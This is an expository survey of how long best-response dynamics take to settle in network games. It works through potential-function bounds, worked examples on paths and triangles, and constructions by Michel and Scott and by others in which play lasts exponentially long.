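# How long agents on a network take to settle when each best-responds to its neighbours

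## Agents on a graph who respond to their neighbours

In best-response dynamics, a process from game theory, the members of a group repeatedly revise their choices, each time picking the option with the highest payoff given the others' current choices. When each member's payoff depends only on the few others it is directly linked to, the process models how a technical standard, a language or an opinion takes hold in a social network. Engineers use the same model for robots that have to agree on a task. Most of the theory concerns where the process ends, and less attention has gone to how long it takes. For a well-studied family of these games, in which neighbours benefit from each other's effort, Misiak and Dziubiński (2026), in *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*, find that the end points are quite well understood but the time to reach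 them is hardly known.

### The model

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join some pairs of nodes. One agent (a "player" in game theory) sits at each node, and its neighbours are the agents it shares an edge with. Every agent has a short list of actions and plays one at a time, the same one towards all its neighbours. A profile lists each agent's current action. The two agents joined by an edge play a small game with each other, and an agent's payoff is the sum of what it earns on its edges. This arrangement is called a polymatrix game. *Some coordination problems are harder than others* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the simplest kind of network game.

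An agent's best response is an action that gives it the highest payoff against its neighbours' current actions. In a stable profile, every agent plays a best response, so none gains by switching alone. Such a profile is called a pure Nash equilibrium, where "pure" means that each agent plays a single action without randomising.

A move is one agent's switch to a better action. A round gives each agent one chance to move, either exactly or on average. In *Classifying Convergence Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games*, Hirvonen, Schmid and colleagues (2021) let every agent act exactly once per round, one at a time, in the least favourable order. Misiak and Dziubiński draw agents at random and count n draws as a round, where n is the number of agents. The two definitions are close but not equivalent, since about 37% of the agents are never drawn in a random round. Convergence time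 is the number of moves or rounds until play reaches a stable profile, and a figure for it is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two it counts.

### Two standard games, and five agents on a path

The edge between agents i and j has a positive weight w_ij. In the coordination game, an agent gains by matching its neighbours, and agent i's payoff is the sum of w_ij over all neighbours j who play the same action as i. In the minority game, the sum is over the neighbours who play a different action.

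When there are two actions, 0 and 1, and every weight is 1, an agent's payoff in the coordination game is the number of neighbours playing the same action as it does. The best response is then the majority rule, under which an agent switches when more than half of its neighbours play the other action (Penna and Viennot, 2016, *Independent Lazy Better-Response Dynamics on Network Games*). If there is a tie, the agent keeps its current action. With unequal weights, one neighbour with a large weight can matter more than several with small weights.

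Suppose five agents are in a line, numbered from left to right, with equal weights and the starting profile 10101. Every agent disagrees with all its neighbours. If agents 2 and 4 move first, everyone plays 1 after two moves. If agents 1, 3 and 5 move first, everyone plays 0 after three. If agent 1 moves and then agent 4, the profile is 00111, and play stops with the group split, because agents 2 and 3 each have one neighbour playing 0 and one playing 1 and so have no reason to switch.

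The edge between agents 1 and 2 now has weight 1, and the edges further right have weights 2, 3 and 4. Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons (2020), in *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints*, used weights in this pattern to make play last as long as possible. Agents 1 to 4 each have their heaviest edge on the right, so their best response is to copy their right-hand neighbour. Agent 5 copies agent 4, its only neighbour. The table shows play from 10101, once with the agents taking turns from left to right and once from right to left.

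| | Turns from left to right | Turns from right to left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10101 | 10101 |
| After round 1 | 01011 (4 moves) | 00000 (3 moves), stable |
| After round 2 | 10111 (3 moves) | |
| After round 3 | 01111 (2 moves) | |
| After round 4 | 11111 (1 move), stable | |

When agents move in order from left to right, each copies a neighbour who has not yet moved, so a round shifts the whole pattern one place to the left. If the order is reversed, each agent copies a neighbour who has just settled. From the same start in the same game, the left-to-right order takes ten moves and the reverse order takes three, and they end in opposite profiles. The gap is wider on longer paths. On a path of 100 agents with weights 1 to 99, the left-to-right order needs 99 rounds and 4,950 moves, while the reverse order needs one round and 50 moves.

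On a path, the minority game becomes the coordination game if the names of the two actions are swapped for every second agent, because differing from a neighbour then counts as matching. The same relabelling works on any graph whose nodes split into two groups with edges only between the groups. It fails on a triangle, where at least two of the three agents must play the same action. In general, a profile of the minority game cuts the agents into two sides, and it is stable when no agent can increase the total weight of the edges crossing the cut by changing sides. Deligkas and colleagues proved that the profile with the largest total payoff is easy to compute in coordination games, even when agents differ in taste. The same task is NP-hard for minority games, so no fast general method is known.

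### Four questions that are easy to run together

For any such game, we can ask whether a stable profile exists, whether play reaches one, how many moves that takes, and which profile play reaches. The answers are largely independent of each other.

A network of two agents may have no pure-strategy equilibrium. If one wants to match and the other wants to differ, one of them always wants to switch, and play cycles through the four profiles forever. This cannot happen in either standard game when weights are symmetric, because every move raises a potential function, which cannot rise forever.

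Agents may fail to reach a stable profile even where one exists. Penna and Viennot point out that two agents in a coordination game who start on different actions and always move at the same time will swap actions forever, although they would settle if either moved alone. The order of turns can also keep agents from settling in games without this symmetry. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026) reports two results on games with randomly drawn payoffs. Heinrich and colleagues showed that in large games, agents who take turns in a fixed rotation rarely reach a stable profile even if there is one. Amiet and colleagues proved that agents who move in a random order reach a stable profile with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of players grows.

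There are often many stable profiles in which play could end. On the equal-weight path, a profile is stable whenever the agents form blocks of at least two who play the same action. With five agents, 6 of the 32 profiles are stable, and with twenty agents, 8,362 are. Montanari and Saberi (2009), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games*, note that the number can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

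A proof that an equilibrium exists does not limit the number of moves needed to reach it. With two actions each, n agents have 2^n profiles. If play never returns to a profile it has left, it must eventually stop, but this alone does not rule out visiting every profile first, which would take 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 agents. The actual number may be far lower. Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons proved that on any tree (a connected graph without cycles, such as a path) two-action play of this kind lasts at most n(n+1)/2 moves, or 210 for 20 agents, whatever the weights and the order of moves.

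Settling can also take exponentially many moves, even on a path. In *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP*, Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy (2026) gave each agent on a path five actions instead of two and chose payoff tables for the edges so that 2k + 1 agents take exactly 2^(k+3) − 7 moves to settle from a given start. Changing the order in which agents move cannot shorten the run, because at every step only one agent can improve its payoff, and it has only one switch that does so. The run takes 8,185 moves with 21 agents and about 9 × 10^15 with 101, or some 285 million years at one move a second.

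A computer that knows all the payoffs can quickly find a stable profile of this game by working along the path, so the time agents need to reach a stable profile differs from the time an outsider needs to calculate one. In some games, both times can be long. *Efficient Equilibria in Polymatrix Coordination Games* (2015) recalls that games with a common payoff on each edge always have a stable profile, but that finding one is PLS-complete, meaning as hard as any search for a local optimum whose single steps are easy to check. Nobody has a fast method for that class.

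### Polynomial and exponential growth

The number of moves grows polynomially in the number of agents, n, if it is bounded by a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It grows exponentially if n is in the exponent, as in 2^n. Adding one agent doubles 2^n, whereas doubling the number of agents only quadruples n².

| Agents (n) | n² moves | At one move a second | 2^n moves | At one move a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
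| 20 | 400 | 7 minutes | 1,048,576 | 12 days |
| 50 | 2,500 | 42 minutes | 1.1 × 10^15 | 36 million years |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^22 years |

With 60 agents, there are more profiles than seconds in the age of the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* makes the same comparison for 60-digit binary numbers.

Theorists compare such quantities using notation that ignores constant factors. For all large enough n, a function f(n) that is O(g(n)) stays below some constant times g(n), and one that is Ω(g(n)) stays above some positive constant times g(n). Heimann and colleagues give a short proof that two-action play on paths and cycles stops within 3n² + 4n moves. That bound and n(n+1)/2 are both O(n²), though for 100 agents the first is 30,400 moves and the second is 5,050.

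Constants matter much more in the exponent. Michel and Scott (2023), in *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut*, constructed a two-action game, a minority game with a few edges that reward matching, in which 8k + 4 agents have exactly one possible run. Its length is Ω(3^k), which is exponential in the number of agents. But for 100 agents, k is 12 and the run takes about 3.2 million moves, or 37 days at one move a second. Knowing that the growth is exponential is therefore not enough to tell whether a particular network will take long to settle.

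"Exponential" can also describe fast convergence. When actions vary continuously, like a level of effort, play often approaches a stable profile without reaching it. "Exponential convergence" then means that the remaining distance shrinks by a constant factor each round, which is usually fast. Misiak and Dziubiński prove such convergence near stable profiles, but also show that the factor can be so close to one that convergence is arbitrarily slow.

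### Why a forecaster needs the time

Predicting behaviour from an equilibrium assumes that the system lasts long enough to reach it. Suppose again that 100 agents are on a path, and that they review their choice of a technical standard once a quarter, from left to right. If the standard will be obsolete in ten years, they have time for 40 rounds but need 99. After ten years, the 41 agents at the right-hand end agree and the other 59 are still switching every quarter. The prediction that everyone will end up on the same standard describes the stable profile correctly, but the system never reaches that profile in its lifetime. A forecast based on the starting profile and the order of moves would be more accurate.

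Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, argued that describing play over a finite horizon requires knowing the rate of convergence. In his model, agents occasionally experiment, which in the long run pushes them towards one particular stable profile. This push is so slow in a large population where anyone may meet anyone that history largely determines what people play, but it can plausibly determine the outcome where agents meet only a few neighbours. Deligkas and colleagues raise a related doubt about agents who try to reason their way to an equilibrium. If even very capable agents could not identify the outcome in reasonable time, it is hard to see why anyone should predict it.

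### What to write down before estimating

The games that took ten moves and three moves on the five-agent path differed only in the order of turns. An estimate of convergence time should state at least the following.

- Payoffs, with the number of actions, the weights, any private preference for an action, and what an agent does on a tie. Going from two actions to five turned a quadratic bound on the path into an exponential run.
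- The graph, edge by edge if possible. If only its general type is available, the estimate holds for that type and may miss the network at hand.
- The starting profile. A worst-case start, a random one and the one observed today can give very different numbers.
- The update schedule, which settles who may move when: one at a time in a fixed or random order, or several at once.
- Noise. Agents make mistakes, and Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, expect as much of robots and AI agents as of people. Noisy agents can leave a stable profile again, so one has to choose between timing the first arrival and timing how long play takes to reach its long-run pattern.
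- Memory, that is, whether agents respond only to their neighbours' current actions or also to what those neighbours did before.
- The stopping rule. It may demand an exactly stable profile or accept one that is close. Misiak and Dziubiński stop the clock once every agent's action lies within a small tolerance of its best response, and a looser tolerance gives a shorter time.

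## Proving that play stops and bounding the number of moves

### Potential functions

The standard proof that play stops goes back to a 1996 article by the game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley. It requires an exact potential, a function Φ that gives each profile a single number. Whenever one agent changes its action and the others keep theirs, Φ must change by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. With s_−i for the actions of everyone except agent i, the condition is

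Φ(t, s_−i) − Φ(s_i, s_−i) = u_i(t, s_−i) − u_i(s_i, s_−i)

for every agent i and every action t to which it could switch.

Agents move only when they gain, so every move raises Φ. *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) explains that play therefore never returns to a profile it has left. The number of profiles is finite, so play must stop, and it can stop only at a stable profile. A stable profile must exist, because nobody can gain by leaving the profile with the highest Φ.

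In the coordination game, let Φ be the total weight of the edges whose two ends play the same action. When agent i switches, only the edges that touch i can change their contribution to Φ. Each of these edges adds its weight w_ij to both Φ and i's payoff exactly when its ends match, so Φ and i's payoff change by the same amount. For the minority game, Φ is the total weight of the edges whose ends differ. The derivation also works when some edges reward matching and others reward differing, as long as each edge rewards both of its agents for the same thing and by the same amount.

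Play also stops when agents have private preferences. *Decentralized Dynamics for Finite Opinion Games* (Ferraioli, Goldberg and Ventre, 2013) studies agents who each hold a belief b_i between 0 and 1 but have to declare either 0 or 1. An agent's cost is the squared distance between its declaration and its belief, plus the weight of every edge to a neighbour who declares the opposite. The sum of all the squared distances and the weights of all the disagreeing edges, with each edge counted once, falls with every improving move, so its negative is a potential. The group's total cost counts each disagreeing edge twice, once for each end, so a move can lower an agent's own cost and raise the potential while increasing the group's total cost.

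On the five-agent path with weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, the potential of the starting profile 10101 is 0, because no neighbours match, and it rises to 10 once everyone agrees. If the agents take turns from left to right, they make ten moves, each of which raises the potential by 1. If they go from right to left, they make three moves, which raise it by 4, 5 and 1.

If neighbours move at the same moment, the potential can fall and the proof fails.

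### Games in which play can cycle

The game between a conformist and a nonconformist, which cycles through all four profiles, has no potential. Suppose each agent earns 1 when it gets what it wants and 0 otherwise. Every move then gains the mover 1, so a potential would have to rise by 4 over a full cycle. This is impossible because the cycle returns to its starting profile, where the potential must have its original value.

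Play can cycle even when everyone wants to match, if two neighbours value matching each other differently. Put three agents on a triangle and let each earn 2 for matching the next agent round the triangle and 1 for matching the previous one. Each agent's best response is to copy the next agent. If they start at 001 and take turns in the order 1, 2, 3, they pass through 011, 010, 110, 100 and 101, return to 001, and repeat the cycle forever. Yet 000 and 111 are both stable, and if agent 3 has the first turn, play stops at 000 after one move. Play also stops if the order is random, after two moves on average, because whenever the three disagree, exactly two of them want to switch, and one of those switches would end play.

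The triangle is a weakly acyclic game. In such games, some sequence of improving moves leads from every profile to a stable one, although other sequences may cycle. *Schedulers, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games* characterises these games by a weak potential, which rises along some such sequence from each profile but not along all. Random play will eventually follow a sequence that reaches a stable profile, but the proof may give a very poor estimate of how long this takes. *Network games with heterogeneous players* (2026) contains an example, for coordinators and anti-coordinators who have limited information and update one at a time. The proof multiplies the probabilities that agents update in the required order along a chain that starts next to a stubborn agent, who never changes. The product is positive, so play reaches the stable profile if there is one. But the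 product includes factors for every agent in the chain, so the waiting time it guarantees grows exponentially with the chain's length.

In other games, a stable profile exists, but from some starting points no order of moves reaches it. If the conformist and the nonconformist also have a third action, which earns each of them 1 when both take it and nothing otherwise, then the profile in which both take it is stable. A pair that starts on the first two actions never gets there, because neither agent gains by trying the third action alone. Heinrich and colleagues, who study random games, note that the literature calls a set of profiles that play cannot leave in this way a "best-response trap".

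*Heterogeneous Mixed Populations of Coordinating, Anticoordinating, and Imitating Individuals* (2022) simulated larger mixed groups in which everyone responds to the total number of cooperators, and some members copy the most successful instead of best-responding. These groups had no equilibrium, one, or several. There were sometimes also several separate sets of profiles within which play fluctuated forever. *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators* (2026) proves that trajectories always converge to an equilibrium in a continuous approximation of similar populations. Because the proof covers only the approximation, it does not rule out endless switching in a group of ten.

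### How often play settles in a random game

*Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2022) examines how common convergence is among all games by drawing every payoff independently at random. About 63% of large games drawn this way have a stable profile. Amiet and colleagues proved that when each player has two actions and a stable profile exists, random-order play almost always finds one. Simulations by Heinrich and colleagues suggest that this also holds with more actions, as long as there are at least three players.

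With a fixed rotation, play rarely reaches a stable profile. For players with two actions each, an upper bound on the probability of reaching one is about 3.5% with 30 players and about 0.2% with 40. Play under a fixed rotation is deterministic, so once a player faces a combination of the others' actions that it has faced before, it responds as before, and play repeats itself from then on. If there are q such combinations, the first repeat comes after roughly √q rounds, as in the birthday problem. The chance of hitting a stable profile in any one round is about 1/q, so play is very likely to start repeating first.

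In simulated three-player games that reached a stable profile, play took the fewest steps on average when players moved in a fixed rotation, and took more as the order became more random.

These percentages are a poor guide to networks, because in a random game every payoff depends on what everyone does, and no two players share an interest. Best response settles much more often when players share some interest. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* compares two-player games with m actions each. With independent payoffs, a large game has about (ln m)/2 cycles on average, counting stable profiles as cycles, and the longest has length of order √m. With identical payoffs, the common payoff is a potential, and the game has about m/2 stable profiles and no other cycles. The same paper reports a result by Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini for games in which the two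 players' payoffs coincide with probability p and are independent otherwise. For any fixed p above zero, the probability that best response reaches a stable profile approaches 1 as the game grows.

### Dividing the range by the smallest gain

A potential also limits how long play can last. If Φ always lies between Φ_min and Φ_max, and no improving move raises it by less than δ, there can be at most

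(Φ_max − Φ_min) / δ

moves, whatever the starting profile and the order of turns. On the weighted five-agent path this gives 10/1 = 10, exactly the number of moves in the left-to-right order. For the path of 100 agents with weights 1 to 99, it gives 4,950, which is again exact.

The bound on the number of moves also limits the number of rounds. When every agent takes a turn in each round, each round before play settles contains at least one move. When agents are picked at random, it takes at most n draws on average to pick one who wants to move, and n draws count as one round. The expected number of rounds is therefore no higher than the bound on moves.

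When every weight is 1, Φ counts edges and each move adds at least one to the count, so play lasts at most one move per edge. *Local approximation of the Maximum Cut in regular graphs* (2019) points out that this bound is linear in the number of agents if no agent has more than a fixed number of neighbours. A hundred agents have 200 edges between them if each has four neighbours, and 4,950 if they are all linked to each other. An agent with an even number of neighbours gains at least 2 when it moves, so the bound halves if every agent has an even number. With two actions and a random start, half the edges already count towards Φ on average, which halves the expected bound.

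In dense networks, the bound grows as n², and *Stabilization Time in Minority Processes* (Papp and Wattenhofer, 2019) shows that play can take that long. Its example of a minority game is a neighbourhood of Wi-Fi routers that each look for the least crowded channel. In the paper's construction, m agents with no links among themselves all have the same 2m "trigger" neighbours. Each of the m agents has almost equal numbers of neighbours on the two sides, so all m switch whenever one trigger does. The 2m triggers switch one after another, so the group makes 2m² moves. Including the fixed agents that hold the triggers in place, the network has about 9m agents, so the number of moves is quadratic in its size.

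That run needs an unfavourable order of turns. But Papp and Wattenhofer also built minority games that last almost n² moves even under the order that makes play shortest. By contrast, coordination games with equal weights always settle in O(n) moves under a well-chosen order.

If the weights are whole numbers, each gain is at least 1 and the bound is the sum of all weights. Multiplying weights with k decimal places by 10^k makes them whole numbers without changing anyone's best response, but it makes the bound up to 10^k times larger. Ferraioli and colleagues bounded the opinion game at O(10^k · n² · w_max) moves, where w_max is the largest weight.

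Beliefs can make the gain from a move tiny even if all weights are 1. An agent with belief 0.5001 whose neighbours are evenly split gains only 0.0002 by switching from 0 to 1, though a belief of 0.75 would lead to the same choices in every situation. Ferraioli and colleagues therefore began by replacing each belief with 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1 without altering any best response. In the new game every move gains at least ½, so play stops within 2(|E| + n) moves, where |E| is the number of edges. Since the agents make the same moves in both games, the bound also holds for the original.

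When edge weights can be any real numbers, the smallest gain can be arbitrarily small. For example, an agent whose three edges have weights 3, 4 and 7.000001 may switch for a gain of 0.000001. The only general bound left comes from the fact that no profile occurs twice, which allows up to 2^n − 1 moves when each of the n agents has two actions. A better potential argument cannot reduce this bound to a polynomial, because some opinion games have exponentially long sequences of best responses, as Ferraioli and colleagues showed.

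The next table applies these bounds to a two-action game among 100 agents with four neighbours each.

| Weights | Upper bound on moves |
|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 200 |
| Whole numbers from 1 to 10 | 2,000 |
| Up to 10, with three decimal places | 2,000,000 |
| Any real numbers | 1.3 × 10^30 |

The bound also implies that a run of M moves is possible only if the range of the potential is at least M times the smallest gain. The five-action path by Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy takes about 9 × 10^15 moves with 101 agents. It has 100 edges, so the payoffs on at least one edge must span about 9 × 10^13 times the smallest gain for which any agent moves. Play can last that long only if agents respond to differences in the fourteenth digit. It is hard to believe that people choosing a technical standard would do this, though software that compares exact numbers could.

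### Three neighbours or fewer

Play can be short even when the weights are large. Replacing the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the five-agent path with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 raises their sum, and therefore the bound, from 10 to 1,111. But each agent still copies the same neighbour as before, so play is unchanged and still takes at most ten moves. The best bound is the lowest one given by any weights that lead to the same best responses.

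This idea is particularly useful when agents have three neighbours. Leaving ties aside, each agent then responds in one of two ways. If one edge outweighs the other two together, the agent responds only to the neighbour on that edge. Otherwise any two edges outweigh the third, and the agent responds to the majority of its neighbours. The weights have no other influence, so if all agents are of the majority kind, setting every weight to 1 changes no agent's response, and play stops within 3n/2 moves.

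Networks that mix the two kinds are harder to analyse. Poljak (1995), in *Integer Linear-Programs and Local Search for Max-Cut*, proved that the minority game still stops within O(n²) moves if every agent has three neighbours, whatever the weights. Poljak associates an integer linear program with each such network and analyses when these programs have solutions. Tscheuschner (2012), in *The Complexity of Local Max-Cut*, notes that the result easily extends to networks where some agents have fewer than three neighbours.

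A fourth neighbour lets an agent respond in a new way, by following the majority of three neighbours and ignoring the fourth. This requires any two of the three edges to outweigh the third plus the ignored one, so each of the three must be heavier than the ignored edge. If these three edges lead to an agent that responds only to its remaining neighbour, the edge to that neighbour must outweigh all three together, so it has more than three times the weight of the ignored edge. Repeating the pattern makes the weights grow exponentially under any choice of weights that gives the same best responses.

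Play can take exponentially long when agents have up to four neighbours. Michel and Scott's exponential game stays within this limit, and Tscheuschner showed that in some games with four neighbours, every order of moves takes exponentially long. Once agents can have five neighbours, finding a stable profile may be hard even for a computer that need not imitate the agents. Elsässer and Tscheuschner (2010) proved in *Settling the Complexity of Local Max-Cut (Almost) Completely* that the problem is then PLS-complete.

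### Agents who need more than a bare majority

So far, agents have switched for any gain. People often need a stronger reason, and may abandon a product only when 70% of their contacts have done so. In *A General Stabilization Bound for Influence Propagation in Graphs*, Papp and Wattenhofer (2020) worked out how much this reluctance shortens play when all weights are equal. In their model, an edge is a conflict if its two agents choose differently in a coordination game, or alike in a minority game. An agent switches only if at least a fraction (1 + λ)/2 of its edges are conflicts, where λ lies between 0 and 1. A threshold of 70% corresponds to λ = 0.4.

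When an agent with d neighbours switches, the number of conflicts in the network falls by at least λd. If all n agents have d neighbours, the network has nd/2 edges and so starts with at most nd/2 conflicts. Play therefore stops after at most n/(2λ) moves, which is 125 for 100 agents at the 70% threshold. Play can last much longer only if some agents have many more neighbours than others.

The slow networks exploit this inequality. Well-connected agents start with many conflicts, but use up a lot of them whenever they switch. Agents with few neighbours use up few. The worst networks therefore pass conflicts down through a series of levels, from the best-connected agents to the least connected, who can then switch many times. Let φ be the share of its neighbours to which each agent passes conflicts on. From one level to the next, the number of neighbours falls by a factor of (1 − φ)/φ, and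 the number of switches per agent rises by a factor of (1 − φ)/(λ + φ). A small φ gives few levels with a large increase at each, while a large φ gives many levels with a small increase. The best compromise for someone who wants play to last is

f(λ) = max log[(1 − φ)/(λ + φ)] / log[(1 − φ)/φ], with φ between 0 and (1 − λ)/2.

At the lowest level, about n agents each switch about n^f(λ) times. Papp and Wattenhofer proved that the longest possible run is of order n^(1 + f(λ)), up to an arbitrarily small change in the exponent. The formula gives the following values.

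| Share of conflicts needed to switch | Exponent 1 + f(λ) | n^(1 + f(λ)) for n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 50% | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| 60% | 1.51 | 34,000 |
| 70% | 1.27 | 6,400 |
| 80% | 1.13 | 2,400 |
| 90% | 1.05 | 1,400 |

The last column leaves out constant factors, so it shows how the scale changes but does not predict the number of moves. Most of the reduction comes from the first few percentage points above one half. The agents also stop in a different place, where nobody has enough conflicts to switch but many may still have a majority against them. With arbitrary weights, exponentially long runs remain possible even when agents are reluctant to switch.

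### A game that settles in two rounds

Some games settle so quickly that we can prove it without a potential. In the best-shot public goods game, each agent chooses whether to produce a good at a cost c between 0 and 1. An agent receives a benefit of 1 if it or any of its neighbours produces the good. Its best response is therefore to produce if no neighbour does, and otherwise not to produce. In a stable profile, no two producers are neighbours, and every non-producer has a neighbour who produces.

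Hirvonen and colleagues proved that if agents act one at a time, each once per round, play reaches such a profile within two rounds from any start on any network. After the first round, no two neighbours both produce, because the one who acted later would have seen the other produce and chosen not to. So in the second round, no producer has a reason to stop. The only agents who switch are those with no producing neighbour, who start producing. When the round ends, every agent either produces or has a neighbour who does, and still no two producers are neighbours.

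The agents make at most 2n moves in total, even if their turns are not organised in rounds. An agent starts to produce only when none of its neighbours is producing. From then on its neighbours have no reason to start, so it never has a reason to stop. Each agent can therefore stop at most once and start at most once.

In a minority game, an agent that has just switched actions can have reason to switch back after one more neighbour moves. Hirvonen and colleagues showed that on some networks of n agents with three neighbours each, the equal-weight minority game takes at least on the order of log n rounds if all agents start with the same action. The bound of one move per edge limits these games to at most 3n/2 moves.

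## Finding networks on which play lasts exponentially long

With arbitrary weights, the potential argument does not rule out exponentially long play. Showing that it happens requires building a network, choosing a starting profile and counting the moves.

On some networks, play can last exponentially long under one order of moves but end quickly under another, while on others every order is exponentially long. Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy (2026), in *Closing All-Exp Gaps in Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, call these the is-exp and the all-exp property. A class of games has the all-exp property if it contains infinitely many games, each with a starting profile from which every sequence of improving moves is exponentially long. Even a planner who knows all the payoffs and chooses who moves next cannot end play early from such a profile.

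### A network with only one possible run

The exponential game by Michel and Scott has the all-exp property even though no agent has more than four neighbours. Monien and Tscheuschner had built a network of this kind in 2010, but it was much larger, with 28 agents in each repeating unit compared with 8 in Michel and Scott's, according to *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026).

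Most edges in the network have positive weights, which reward the two agents for differing, as in any minority game. A few have negative weights, which in effect reward the agents for matching. The network has k levels on top of a base pair and consists of the following parts.

- The base pair is two agents who start on different actions and share an edge of weight 7.
- Each level j, from 1 to k, is a path of eight agents who start on alternating actions. Its seven edges have weights 7, 5, 5, 3, 3, 1 and 1, all multiplied by 8^j. The first agents of all levels start on the same action.
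- Agents 2, 4 and 6 of each level also have an edge to the first agent of the level below, with weights 8^j, −8^j and 8^j. Agents 3, 5 and 7 have an edge to the last agent of the level below, with weights 1, −1 and 1.
- A trigger agent starts on the same action as agent 1 of the top level, and shares an edge of weight 8^(k+1) with it. One more agent keeps the trigger agent in place through an edge of twice that weight.

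The starting profile would be stable without the trigger agent, which lets agent 1 of the top level gain by moving. The rest of the play depends on how three kinds of agent respond.

Agents 2, 4, 6 and 8 respond only to the agent before them on the path. Agent 2, for example, has an edge of weight 7 × 8^j to agent 1, more than the combined weight of its other two edges, 6 × 8^j. Whenever agent 1 moves, agent 2 moves next.

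Agents 3, 5 and 7 each have two path edges of equal weight. When an agent's two neighbours on the path play different actions, these edges cancel out, and the edge of weight 1 to the level below determines the agent's best response. That edge leads to the last agent of the level below, which moves only at the end of that level's run. Agent 3 therefore keeps its action until the level below has finished, however heavy its other edges are.

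The first agent of the level below has three edges of size 8^j to agents 2, 4 and 6. Its own path edge weighs only 7 × 8^(j−1), which is less than any one of the three, so it follows the majority of them. The weights grow by a factor of eight because with a factor of seven or less, the agent's own path edge could keep it from moving. Because the middle weight is negative, the majority changes each time as agents 2, 4 and 6 move in turn, and each change starts a new run of the level below. If all three weights were positive, the majority would change only once.

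So a level's run starts with agents 1 and 2, followed by the whole run of the level below, agents 3 and 4, the level below again, agents 5 and 6, the level below a third time, and agents 7 and 8. The table shows the run in the smallest case, which has one level, the base pair and the two extra agents. The level's edges have weights 56, 40, 40, 24, 24, 8 and 8, and the trigger edge has weight 64.

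| Moves | Who moves | Gains | Agents 1 to 8 afterwards | Base pair afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 01010101 | 01 |
| 1–2 | Agents 1 and 2 | 8, 8 | 10010101 | 01 |
| 3–4 | Base pair | 1, 6 | 10010101 | 10 |
| 5–6 | Agents 3 and 4 | 1, 8 | 10100101 | 10 |
| 7–8 | Base pair | 1, 6 | 10100101 | 01 |
| 9–10 | Agents 5 and 6 | 1, 8 | 10101001 | 01 |
| 11–12 | Base pair | 1, 6 | 10101001 | 10 |
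| 13–14 | Agents 7 and 8 | 1, 8 | 10101010 | 10 |

By the end, all ten of these agents have switched actions. Any two neighbours among them still match or differ as they did at the start, so only the trigger edge's contribution to the potential has changed. The fourteen gains therefore add up to that edge's weight, 64.

Let L(k) be the number of moves with k levels. The top level makes 8 moves and sets off three runs of the level below, so

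L(k) = 8 + 3L(k − 1), with L(0) = 2,

which gives L(k) = 6 × 3^k − 4. The network has 8k + 4 agents, and every eight further agents roughly triple the run.

| Levels | Agents | Moves | At one move a second | Largest weight (smallest = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 14 | 14 seconds | 128 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 50 seconds | 1,024 |
| 10 | 84 | 354,290 | 4 days | 1.7 × 10^10 |
| 20 | 164 | 20,920,706,402 | 663 years | 1.8 × 10^19 |

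Some agents move far more often than others. With 84 agents, each agent on the top level moves once, while the two agents in the base pair move 59,049 times each and together make a third of all moves.

Michel and Scott also prove that at every point before the end, exactly one agent can gain by moving. An even-numbered agent can gain only right after its predecessor moves. An odd-numbered agent can gain only once the level below has finished, and the first agent of a lower level can gain only after agent 2, 4 or 6 in the level above moves. Therefore, no choice of mover can shorten the run. Letting all agents revise at once does not shorten it either, because all but one would keep their action. If agents are drawn at random, the expected number of rounds equals the number of moves. A fixed rotation can fit several moves into a round, but each agent moves at most once per round, so the 84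 agents need at least 59,049 rounds.

The result depends on the starting profile. If the trigger agent and the agent that holds it in place swap their starting actions, the profile is stable and nobody moves. The all-exp property requires only one starting profile per network from which play lasts exponentially long, and does not depend on how common such profiles are.

As on the five-action path, a computer given the payoffs can find a stable profile quickly. Kaznatcheev and Volgering show that the network's pathwidth is exactly 4, so a program can work through it from one end to the other, considering only five agents at a time. Five agents with two actions each have 32 joint choices, so the program can find even the profile with the highest potential in time proportional to the number of levels.

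### When the long run needs a chosen order

The exponential run that Ferraioli and colleagues found in opinion games shows how much weaker the is-exp property is. All agents in their example have belief ½, so they have no preference of their own and play a weighted coordination game. The network is a chain of six-agent units, plus one extra agent at the start. One agent in each unit acts as a switch for the next unit, which can make two moves when the switch goes from 0 to 1 and ten when it goes back to 0. During those ten moves, that unit's own switch goes from 0 to 1 and back twice, so each unit goes through twice as many cycles as the one before it. With 16 units, or 97 agents, the run lasts 786,418 moves.

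But the run is this long only if an adversary chooses who moves. Fifteen of the 16 units each have an agent that would gain by moving from the start, but the adversary never gives it a turn. In the first unit, two agents could change to 0 right away, which would keep that unit's switch from ever moving. If these two go first and the agents the adversary ignored go next, everyone plays 0 after 18 moves. Ferraioli and colleagues left open whether opinion games can take exponentially long when agents take turns in a fixed rotation or in random order.

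Kaznatcheev and Volgering explain how to close such shortcuts. They began with an older chain of units in which many agents could have a move available at once, and in which play was exponentially long if the agent with the largest gain always went first. They added two control agents to each unit so that a unit can act only after the neighbouring unit has finished, which makes the long run the only possible one. With m units of eight agents each, it takes 10(2^m − 1) moves, or 40,950 with 96 agents. The weights that carry the doubling along the chain grow exponentially, but those that carry signals back grow only linearly. In Michel and Scott's network, the edges that carry signals back have weight 1 at every level. These weights can be so small because they only have to break ties.

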